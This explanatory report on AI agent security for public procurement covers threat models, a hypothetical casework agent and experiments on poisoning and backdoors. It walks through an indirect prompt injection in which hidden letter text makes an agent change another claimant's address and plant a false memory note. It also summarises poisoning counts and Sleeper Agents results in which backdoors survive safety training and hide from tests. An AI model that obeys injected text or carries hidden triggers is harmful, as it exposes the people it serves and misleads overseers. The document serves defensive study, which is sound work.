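# Attack surfaces of AI agents from design to operation, and procurement checklists for government

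## What an AI agent is, and the stages at which it can be attacked

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human intervention. For example, an agent that files travel expenses reads the receipts, fills in the claim, submits it through the employer's system and, if the system rejects a hotel bill, looks for the reason and tries again. A chatbot would answer questions about the claim but leave these steps to the user. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, reports that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

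Software that can act for its user can also act for anyone else who finds a way to steer it. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence it or extract something from it. An agent's attack surface is large because it reads material from strangers while having access to its user's systems, and because several companies have usually worked on it before it is delivered.

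### The parts of an agent

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a consultation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains the closest thing to an official US definition of an AI agent. It defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. NIST asked only about systems whose actions make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots.

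The model is a large file of numbers that a developer has fitted to enormous quantities of text. Given some text, it produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It does nothing else by itself. The surrounding software, which engineers now often call the harness, turns the model's text into action. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, maintains state and produces effects outside itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word more narrowly in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates.

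A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as search, email, a database or code execution. Some tools come with the harness. Others come from MCP servers, which are programs that provide tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. A skill is a downloadable package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. A tool's protections can depend on where it comes from. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a sandbox, a confined area that limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the sandbox covers only the built-in command tool, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails.

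The remaining parts are data sources (files, records, mailboxes, the web), memory that persists between sessions, and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give the agent access to other systems). Anthropic points out that even if the model is well trained, an attacker can still get in through a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

### The loop

Bolin describes the loop that Codex runs, which he regards as the core of every agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the working environment, and sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back, so whatever the tool brought in becomes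 part of the model's input. The loop repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Each new prompt contains the full text of the previous one. A sentence that enters with the third tool result is therefore still in the prompt at the thirtieth, and in the user's next turn, unless the harness has condensed the history to save space. The agent's main output is often a change outside the conversation, such as the code a programming agent writes on the user's machine. The agent's closing message only describes that change.

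### Why the loop creates risk

Older software handles instructions and data differently. A database engine, for example, executes a query but only stores or compares the name a visitor types into a web form. Careless programming used to let visitors insert commands through such forms, an attack known as SQL injection. Programmers fixed this by sending the query and the name to the engine separately, so that the engine cannot run the name as part of the query.

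Language models do not separate instructions from data. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, that a model only ever predicts the next token. The vendor's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one run of text.

Harnesses do label the pieces of a prompt. Codex gives each item a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, with system text above developer text and developer text above the user's. But the label is a weak signal. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds, even when that conflicts with its label. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) had proposed a formal description of the missing separation between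 instructions and data, and a way to estimate it from a model's answers alone, though only for models that reply once and do not hold a conversation.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this gap. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a job applicant can attack a recruiter's system without any access to it, by hiding a line in a CV that tells the system to approve the application.

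David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever close the gap completely, though his argument, which is based on how the models work, is not a proof. Developers can partly address the gap by training models to rank instructions above data, marking outside text as data, and watching for known attacks. Anthropic sells agents and so has reason to sound confident, but it also writes that its safeguards, even combined, are no guarantee.

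A person can often disregard a chatbot's bad answer before it does any harm, but an agent's output goes to a tool. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. By that reasoning, the agent's permissions deserve at least as much attention as the filters on the model's input.

### Borrowed privileges and planted faults

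A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its own privileges for someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the agent's own account took these actions. Programmers can fix this kind of flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce how often they are confused and how much harm results.

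The main way to reduce an agent's attack surface is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs, for only as long as needed. A calendar assistant, for example, would see only the meetings of the person asking. David C also relays a stricter version from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this version, while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more access than the stranger. This rule is simple, but it makes agents less useful, since much of the reason for having one is to let it act on what outsiders write.

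Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from or retrieves. For example, someone might publish web pages that make false claims about which documents prove identity, and a developer might later collect those pages for training. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a programming model might write sound code except in projects that mention a particular company. An attacker can install a backdoor through poisoned training data or through access to the model file.

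NIST lists these dangers alongside indirect prompt injection. It also lists one that can arise without an attacker, in which an uncompromised model pursues its goal in a harmful way. Tight permissions help against this danger too.

### The four stages

Some of these attacks begin before an agent is deployed and others while it is in use, so security agencies group the risks by stage of the system's life. Britain's NCSC issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in 2023 with its American counterpart, CISA, and many other partners. The guidelines use four stages, and the Australian Signals Directorate uses the same four for agents. ETSI, a European standards body, uses five, with end of life as a separate stage, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. In the four-stage version, operation includes both updates and retirement.

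At the design stage, designers decide what the agent is for, which model and tools it will have, and which actions a person must approve. Attackers seldom interfere with this stage directly, but they later exploit mistakes made in it, such as letting the same model read strangers' mail and make payments.

During development, engineers train or select the model, write the harness and assemble the tools. An attacker can reach the training data, the model file, and any outside code, skill or MCP server the engineers add.

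During deployment, an organisation connects the agent to its mailboxes and databases and gives it the credentials and permissions to use them. At this stage an attacker can exploit overly broad access, steal a key that several agents share, or publish a malicious tool under a familiar-looking name in the hope that someone installs it.

Once an agent is in operation, an attacker can influence anything it reads, including letters, web pages and tool results. An attacker can also plant false or hostile entries in the agent's memory (memory poisoning), tamper with an update, or use an account left open after the agent is retired.

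The stages classify attacks by where the attacker finds an opening, but the damage may appear much later. For example, a backdoor planted during development does its harm in operation. The stages also overlap. Bolin mentions that an MCP server can change the list of tools it offers during a conversation, so the tools checked at deployment may not be the ones in use a month later.

### Who controls each stage

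Four kinds of organisation share control of an agent in government. The model developer trains the model, and the agent vendor builds the harness and sells the product. An integrator connects the product to the buyer's systems. The agency, which is the public body that buys the agent, decides what it may do and runs it day to day.

One firm can hold several of these places. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with their developers, reports that OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent. With HubSpot's Breeze, by contrast, which businesses use to make agents from templates, OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot provides the platform, and the customer fills in the template and chooses which actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the resulting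 agents, and its customers have no way to inspect the model. Like HubSpot, most vendors build on another company's model, since nearly all the agents in the index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

The model developer and the vendor thus handle most of design and development. The agency and its vendor or integrator share the work of deployment. The agency is then responsible for operation, although the vendor still ships updates and the model developer may replace the underlying model. The Australian Signals Directorate divides its advice in a similar way. Its advice on design is mainly for developers, and its advice on development is for developers and vendors. It addresses operators, the agency's role, only from deployment onward, but suggests that they consult the advice on earlier stages when choosing a product.

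As a result, the party that bears the consequences knows the least about how the agent was developed. NCSC observed in its guidelines that users typically lack the visibility or expertise to assess the risks in the systems they use, and concluded that providers should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents describing only the model can give a buyer false assurance, because an agent's risks depend on its tools and on how much autonomy it has in a particular deployment.

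### The steps of a public purchase

A public purchase usually has six steps, though names and rules differ between countries and small purchases often follow a shorter process. The agency first defines the need, including the task, the data it involves and the limits any solution must respect. It then issues a tender, which sets out the requirements and invites suppliers to bid. In the evaluation, it compares the bids against criteria it announced beforehand, sometimes with a demonstration or trial. The contract makes the winning bid binding and sets the price and the remedies for failure. At acceptance, the agency checks that the delivered system does what the contract requires. Contract management covers the years that follow, including changes to the product, renewal and exit.

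By the time the agency writes down its need, a finished agent is usually already on sale, so the agency can rarely change how it was designed or developed. It can still demand evidence about both stages and reject the product, though rejecting it costs much more after the contract is signed. The agency's direct influence begins with deployment, between the contract and acceptance, and continues through operation under contract management. An agency that commissions a custom agent, or builds one on a platform like HubSpot's, takes over part of the design and becomes responsible for the mistakes in that part.

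### A casework agent

A hypothetical benefits agency buys an agent for its correspondence unit. The agent reads letters from the public, retrieves the case file, drafts a reply and, when a letter reports a move, can change the address in the record. An integrator has connected the vendor's product to the agency's case system.

| Part | In the casework agent | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A commercial language model on its developer's servers | Receives whatever the harness sends; has no access of its own |
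| Harness | The vendor's software, with standing instructions from the agency | Runs the loop and calls the four tools below |
| Letter reader | Opens scanned letters and emails in the incoming queue | Read only |
| Case-file search | Finds and opens files, including earlier letters and staff notes | Read any file in the case system |
| Draft editor | Writes replies into a queue | Create drafts; a caseworker sends or discards them |
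| Address tool | Edits one field, the postal address | Change the address in any record, at once and without staff approval |
| Memory | Short notes on each case, kept between sessions | Read and write |
| Reference data | The agency's guidance on benefits and procedure | Read only |
| Credential | One service account in the case system | Covers the case-file search and the address tool |

The agent cannot send a letter, make or stop a payment, close a case or browse the web.

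## Threat models that divide an agent's life into stages

A threat model describes who might attack a system, how they could get in, what harm they could do and what would stop them. Analysts write it before anything has gone wrong, working mainly from documents and diagrams, so a buyer can produce one before installing anything. The list of what each part of the casework agent is allowed to do is already a start.

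Most published threat models for agents organise threats by stage of the agent's life cycle (from design to operation), by part of the running agent, or by step of the attack.

### An attack on the casework agent

Suppose someone wants to intercept the benefits agency's letters to their former partner. They email the agency a letter about a minor matter of their own and add a paragraph in the same colour as the background. In that paragraph, they instruct the agent to find the former partner's file, replace the postal address with one they control, and record in its memory that the former partner confirmed the move by telephone.

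The agent follows these instructions and then drafts a normal reply to the visible part of the letter. A caseworker reads the draft, finds nothing wrong and sends it. From then on, the agency's letters to the former partner go to the attacker. If the former partner complains, a note in the agent's memory supports the false address.

An analyst building a threat model assumes that an AI model might obey such a paragraph and works out the consequences. Measuring how often a particular model would obey it requires an experiment.

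### The life cycle

Later guidance on agents has kept the life-cycle approach of NCSC's 2023 guidelines. For example, CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) offers controls across the development life cycle, with examples at different levels of autonomy, including coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency released it in June 2026 as an addendum to its 2024 guidelines for AI systems, after a public consultation from October to December 2025. The measures are voluntary, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes.

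In a life-cycle threat model, the attack on the casework agent belongs to operation, because that is when the letter arrives, but its causes lie in earlier stages. During design, the vendor let the model that reads strangers' letters change records without approval. During deployment, the integrator connected the agent through one account that can open every file, although each letter normally concerns only one file. Development matters less here, though the model developer could have trained the model to resist instructions in letters more often.

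Dividing an agent's life into stages shows who has to deal with each weakness and by when. The agency can ask about an approval step before it signs the contract, and it can limit the account's permissions when the integrator connects the agent. Knowing which stage a weakness comes from also helps the agency choose a remedy. If the product has no approval step, the agency needs a change to the product or a different one, but if the integrator switched the step off, the agency only needs to change a setting.

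However, the life cycle is a poor guide to how text moves through the agent. An analyst could work through all four stages without considering the note in the agent's memory.

### The parts of a running agent

An analyst who starts from the parts is more likely to find that note. The fullest scheme of this kind comes from Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security. The survey began with about 100 candidate works and kept about 40 for full reading. It lists eight places where an attacker can get in:

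- prompts and other content the model reads
- the process that adds documents to a searchable store
- the search that retrieves them
- tools
- connected services such as email and cloud accounts
- memory
- links to other agents
- the supply chain of models, data and software

For each one, the survey lists what an attacker needs and how long the effect lasts. An attack through memory, for instance, requires a memory the agent can write to and lasts as long as the entry remains there.

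Trust boundaries are central to this scheme. They are the points where material passes between parts that deserve different amounts of trust, such as between outside content and the model's input, or between the model's output and whatever carries it out. Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted author of code and checking every request it makes before anything runs. The parts that must not fail form the "trusted computing base", which consists of the model file and its standing instructions, the software that runs and confines the tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the organisation's own document collections together with the process that fills them.

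Applying this to the casework agent reveals a weakness that the life cycle does not show. The case-file system contains earlier letters from the public, although it looks like one of those trusted collections because only staff and the agent can open it. If a hostile letter arrived last year, it enters the model's input again through the case-file search whenever the agent opens that file, so a filter on the incoming queue would miss it.

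Dehghantanha also separates an attacker's goals into enablers, which give the attacker more power, and outcomes, which do the damage. In the example, the false note and the use of the agent's access are enablers, and the outcome is that a stranger reads someone's letters. This distinction suggests a control that doesn't involve AI. If the agency posts a confirmation to the old address after every change, the former partner will learn of the change even if every other control has failed.

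*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) proposes another scheme, ATFAA, which groups nine threats into five domains. Three of the domains roughly match parts of an agent, namely its reasoning, memory and use of tools. The other two are circumvention of governance and violations of trust boundaries, which include confusion over whose identity an agent is using. The emphasis on reasoning is useful because an attacker may be able to change how an agent divides up a task or chooses between options without making it say anything odd, so a reviewer who reads only the final draft would have no reason to notice.

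Narajala and Narayan also sort their threats under STRIDE, an older scheme that many software teams already use. It stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The attack on the casework agent fits at least four of these categories. It tampers with a record, discloses letters, gives an outsider the agent's privileges, and lets the attacker deny involvement because the log shows only the agent's account. STRIDE lets a security team fit agents into its existing routine, but someone still has to describe how an attack that falls under four categories unfolds.

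The evidence behind ATFAA is thin. Narajala and Narayan reviewed the literature, consulted a panel of seven researchers and practitioners, and examined known incidents and hypothetical cases. They write in the abstract that the threats "aren't just theoretical", but in the limitations section they describe the framework as based mainly on theory and leave testing against live systems to future work. A buyer can use the framework as a list of threats to look into, without assuming that all nine are equally real.

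### The steps of an attack

Security teams often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a series of steps that a defender has several chances to interrupt. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents and other applications built on language models. It uses "promptware" to mean text, images or audio that cause such an application to behave like malicious software. Most of the chain's seven steps appear in the attack on the casework agent.

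Initial access happens when the hidden paragraph enters the model's input. The next step is privilege escalation, which Brodt and colleagues use to mean jailbreaking, or getting a model to do something its training or standing instructions forbid. In ordinary computing, the term means gaining the rights of a more powerful account. The attacker can skip this step because changing an address is part of the agent's normal work. As Brodt and colleagues note, initial access alone may be enough when the hidden instructions call for something the model would do anyway. A filter that looks for jailbreaking attempts would therefore find little in this letter.

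Reconnaissance comes next, whereas in a conventional intrusion it comes before the break-in. The agent itself searches the case system for the former partner's file, so the attacker does not need to know the case number. The false note in memory provides persistence. Command and control, which means sending new orders to a system already under the attacker's influence, is difficult because the agent cannot browse the web. The attacker would have to send another letter. Lateral movement, the spread to other systems, would require another system to act on what the agent writes. This could happen if the agency later bought a second agent that reads the first one's notes. The last step, actions on objective, is changing the address and intercepting the letters.

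The main benefit of this model is that it puts events in order, so a security team can see where to look. Even if the letter gets past every filter, the agency could notice that a letter about one case led the agent to open an unrelated file, or that there is a note about a telephone call on a day when the telephone system recorded none.

Brodt and colleagues support the chain with 36 prominent studies and incidents. In their abstract, they count at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more steps, but in their introduction they count at least 15. Either count is enough to show that such attacks exist, but not how common they are, because the collection consists of prominent cases and mixes researchers' demonstrations with real incidents. For the same reason, their finding that attacks grew from three steps to five over three years may not hold for attacks in general. They accept that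 attackers may skip or combine steps, and do not present the chain as a rigid classification.

The more serious limit for a buyer is that the chain begins when an attacker delivers a prompt. It leaves out training-data poisoning, and Brodt and colleagues explicitly exclude conventional software exploits. An agency that used only this model would check incoming text closely but pay very little attention to flaws already in the agent it had bought.

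### Catalogues of known threats

Analysts can take some threats from published lists. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of numbered techniques for attacking AI systems. Dehghantanha matches the entry points in *SoK* to both. Prompt injection, for example, is the first risk on OWASP's 2025 list, and ATLAS has separate entries for its direct and indirect forms. The casework agent's power to change any address would come under OWASP's "Excessive Agency" risk.

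Shared names help a buyer and a supplier check that they mean the same thing, and an analyst can go through a catalogue at the end to look for anything the analysis missed. But the catalogues also have gaps. OWASP's 2025 list has no separate category for an agent's memory or for messages between agents. ATLAS covers memory poisoning, but Dehghantanha found no direct equivalent in it for the wider spread of an attack from agent to agent.

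Narajala and Narayan complained in 2025 that such frameworks tend to treat the language model as an isolated component. Dehghantanha's later mapping partly addresses this complaint by including ATLAS entries for memory and tool misuse. An agency still has to examine the workflow of the agent it is about to buy to determine which entries apply.

### Working through the casework agent

Such an examination can begin with CSA's addendum, which assesses risk from an agent's capabilities, maps the workflow to find places an attacker could exploit, and then selects controls across the life cycle. Dehghantanha's trust boundaries add detail between these steps. The combined method has six steps: listing the assets and capabilities, drawing the workflow, marking where untrusted data enters, tracing that data to a consequential action, naming the threat, and assigning a control.

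The agency's main assets here are the claimants' personal information, the accuracy of their addresses, the service account's key and the agency's ability to answer letters correctly. Only two of the agent's capabilities, changing addresses and writing notes, take effect without a person's involvement, so they deserve the most attention.

The workflow for a letter that reports a move looks like this:

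1. The letter reader passes the text of the letter to the model.
2. The model requests the case file, and the harness adds the file and any notes from memory to the prompt.
3. The model calls the address tool, which changes the record at once.
4. The model writes a reply into the draft queue and a note into memory.
5. A caseworker sends or discards the draft.

Untrusted data enters at the first step in the letter, and at the second in old letters on file and in notes that the agent may have based on a hostile letter. The agency's own guidance on benefits is safer if few people can edit it. The analyst should also mark what enters through the supplier, such as the model, the outside software in the letter reader and every later update.

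The next step is to trace each of these entry points to an action that matters. A new letter reaches the address tool through the letter reader and the model, without any check. An old letter takes a similar route through the case-file search. Text from either letter can also reach a draft, but a caseworker checks the draft before it goes in the post.

Dehghantanha proposes a measure for such routes, called privilege-escalation distance. The analyst draws the system as a graph in which an arrow joins two parts whenever one can influence the other. If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, then

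PED = min dist(u, π), for all u in U and π in Π.

The distance is the number of arrows on the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action. For the casework agent, the path from letter to letter reader to model to address change has three arrows. If a caseworker had to approve each change, it would have four. A higher number means more barriers, but the basic version counts every arrow equally, so a caseworker who approves everything without looking adds as much to the distance as a careful one. The measure also ignores longer paths, such as the one through memory. It is useful for comparing two versions of the same design, but much less useful for judging whether either is safe.

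The table below gives the result for eight threats, each placed at the stage where the weakness arises.

| Stage | Threat | Opening | Route to harm | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Forged notice of a move | The agent accepts a letter as proof of identity | Someone writes in a claimant's name; the agent changes the address | Staff approval of each change, and a confirmation to the old address |
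| Development | Backdoored model | An attacker altered the training data or the model file | A trigger phrase in a letter makes the model change an address or misstate a rule | Evidence of where the data and model file came from; approval of changes |
| Development | Tampered scanning software | Outside code in the letter reader | The code alters letters before the model reads them, or copies them to an outsider | A list of components, with checks on their source and version |
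| Deployment | Disclosure across cases | One account opens every file | A letter mentions another claimant; the agent copies that person's details into the reply | Access only to the case the letter concerns |
| Deployment | Stolen key | The service account's key in a configuration file | A thief reads files and changes addresses without using the agent | Short-lived keys that work only from the agent's server |
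| Operation | Indirect prompt injection | Hidden text in a new letter or an old one on file | The agent changes another claimant's address | A tool that accepts changes only to the case in hand; approval of changes |
| Operation | Memory poisoning | Notes based on a hostile letter | A later session treats a false note as proof | A recorded source for each note; no reliance on notes as proof of identity |
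| Operation | Unsafe update | The supplier replaces the model or adds a tool | The new version obeys instructions that the old one resisted | Notice of changes, a new test, and a way back to the old version |

An attacker needs no knowledge of AI to forge the notice. The attacker writes an ordinary letter in someone else's name, and the agent does what its designers intended. An analyst who began with a catalogue of AI attacks could easily miss this attack.

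Several of the routes pass through the address tool, so an approval step there would interrupt them regardless of how the attacker got in. If the harness enforces the approval, a thief with the service account's key can bypass it and change addresses directly, but the key is not enough if the case system enforces it. Neither version prevents the agent from disclosing one claimant's details in a reply to another, so the table has a separate control for access to files.

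### Objections to dividing the problem

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) criticise schemes like these in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a survey of 66 studies. They argue that a threat can enter an agent at one boundary, corrupt something elsewhere and do its damage in a third place, so sorting it by a single attribute, such as life-cycle stage or component, hides the path between these places. The attack on the casework agent, for example, enters through a letter, leaves a false note in memory and does its damage in the case system.

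Baek and colleagues propose describing every threat by four attributes: the parts it affects, the boundaries it crosses, the security properties it violates, and the kinds of agent in which researchers have tested it. Each attribute can have several values, so a threat doesn't have to fit a single category. Baek and colleagues state that the scheme does not record the order of events or what caused what, so an analyst who wants the path still has to work it out. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the table's stage column alone, and the column that describes the route to harm partly addresses it.

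Another objection comes from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on the view that accidents often arise from interactions between parts that all work as intended. Its users first list the losses they want to prevent and diagram who controls what, including the people and the information they receive. They then ask when it would be dangerous to take each control action, omit it, mistime it, or stop it too early or too late.

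For the casework agent, these questions lead to the caseworker's review. The caseworker reviews the draft reply after the agent has already changed the address, and the agent's description doesn't guarantee that the draft queue shows the change. A caseworker could reasonably believe that reviewing the draft is enough to check the agent's work. Nobody has then checked the change, even though the address tool works, the draft is accurate and the caseworker is careful. The same analysis would also identify a failure with no attacker, in which the agent doesn't record a genuine move and the claimant misses an important letter.

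A workflow diagram could reveal the same problem if the analyst included the staff and what they see on their screens, but a diagram that follows only data and software will usually leave them out. STPA makes the analyst include them, but it takes more work and requires knowledge of the agency's routines that a supplier seldom has. A small agency could apply only the questions about control actions to the few actions that take effect without approval.

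Consequence-driven engineering, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for power grids and other critical infrastructure, starts instead with the few outcomes that an organisation cannot tolerate. Its users work backwards to the systems that could cause those outcomes, then change the design so that a digital attack alone cannot bring them about. A benefits agency might choose the disclosure of the address of someone who is hiding from a violent relative. It could then block the agent's account from accessing such files and have staff handle those cases. This would protect the files against hidden instructions, a backdoored model, a stolen key and mistakes by the agent.

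Starting from intolerable outcomes is a good way to decide which threats to deal with first, since a table of eight threats gives a nuisance and a catastrophe one row each. But working backwards from an outcome also depends on knowing the routes to it, and tracing the workflow is a better way to find threats that nobody had thought of. The protected address, for example, might appear in a relative's file or in one of the agent's notes, and the agency would find those copies by tracing the workflow.

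### Likelihood and cost

All of these methods can show that an attack route is possible in theory, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how often it would work. Baek and colleagues warn against confusing the threats people know about with the threats researchers have tested. They examined 22 of their 66 studies that attacked agents experimentally and released code, data or other material. Most of these concerned prompts and reasoning, memory or tools, and they usually involved a single agent. Threats that develop over a long time or involve interactions between people and agents received less attention. Baek and colleagues add that this pattern describes their selection and may not hold for all research. Several threats in the casework table, such as the false note that misleads a later session, may therefore have less evidence behind them than their inclusion suggests.

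Estimating cost is no easier. Dehghantanha proposes a measure called cost-exploit susceptibility, the expected total price of an agent's actions while an attacker influences it over a fixed period. The prices include those of calls to outside services, computing, storage and data transfer. The measure works for attacks meant to run up a bill. For the casework agent it would be close to zero, because changing one address uses hardly any computing, however much the change harms the person whose letters go to the wrong place.

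The agency has to estimate that harm itself. Unlike most suppliers, it knows how many claimants have addresses that must stay secret, what its letters contain and how long a wrong address usually goes unnoticed.

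## Experiments that corrupt an agent before delivery

An analyst who lists a backdoored model among the threats to the casework agent assumes that someone could make one and that the backdoor would still work after delivery. Researchers test both assumptions by deliberately corrupting models. They usually train one model on clean data and another on the same data plus harmful examples, then compare the two. The attack success rate is the share of tests with the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Researchers also test the model on ordinary tasks, because a backdoor is easy to notice if it makes the model perform worse or activates without its trigger.

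### Where hostile material enters

A developer first pretrains a model on a very large collection of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, and usually also by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that complete a task. To make the model work as an agent, the developer also trains it on recorded sessions that show what an agent saw and did at each step.

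An outsider can influence pretraining data by publishing pages that a crawler later collects. Fine-tuning examples often come from contractors, any of whom could slip in harmful ones. Recorded sessions may come from a data supplier or from an agent that the developer runs on websites and tools. In the second case, whoever controls a website or tool can influence the recording. Many vendors start from a model published by someone else, who may have built in a backdoor. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds software packages, prompt templates and downloadable skills, through which an attacker can corrupt an agent without changing its model.

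Training works normally in all of these cases. It adjusts the model to make the training examples more likely, so if an action always follows a certain phrase, the model learns to connect them. Clean examples do little to weaken this connection because they rarely contain the phrase.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model file), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.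 They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish to each training set. They trained 72 models in total, including three repetitions of each combination and some extra runs that varied the amount of clean text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by the perplexity of the models' output, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They regarded an increase of 50 after the trigger as noticeable damage, and 250 documents produced an increase of more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherent text.

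Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the training sets of the smallest and largest models. Its last row shows how many documents an attacker would need if success depended on poisoning 0.1% of the data.

| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
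| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to fill 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text, developers can't protect a model by adding more clean text. Adding more may even make the attacker's work easier, since a developer who collects text from more places gives the attacker more places to plant 250 documents.

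Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. Using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to these runs, in which *n* is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

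ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

With 50 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of about 97% for 1,000 training examples and 95% for 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same runs, so this one only summarizes them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar count for a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90% with the trigger and close to zero without it.

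The number still depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, the number needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 to 90. Gibberish and a change of language are also simpler behaviours than misusing a tool.

### Getting planted text into a training set

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, but an outsider has to get them past a crawler and several filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments posted on other people's web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. The chance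 that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. But their planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less poison than Souly's 250 documents. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Graf and colleagues tested only one openly published set of filters. They also posted nothing on live sites, where protection against automated posting would lower the rate.

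### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a Claude model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code, when it saw a cue such as a particular year. They then gave it safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors persisted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests. Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors after pretraining, so the experiment did not cover poisoning during pretraining.

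In later experiments, whether the corruption lasted depended on the behaviour and on the training that followed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data had effects that outlasted post-training for three of four goals: producing gibberish, spreading a false belief and revealing the prompt. The fourth, a backdoor for answering harmful requests, mostly faded.

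Souly and colleagues removed much of their German backdoor with further fine-tuning. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model that they had poisoned during pretraining, further training cut it almost to zero. However, the examples paired German questions with English answers, directly opposing what the backdoor did. A developer who does not suspect a particular backdoor would probably have a less precise remedy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, a specialised method, improved removal even when the trigger was unknown, but that it is not guaranteed to work in general.

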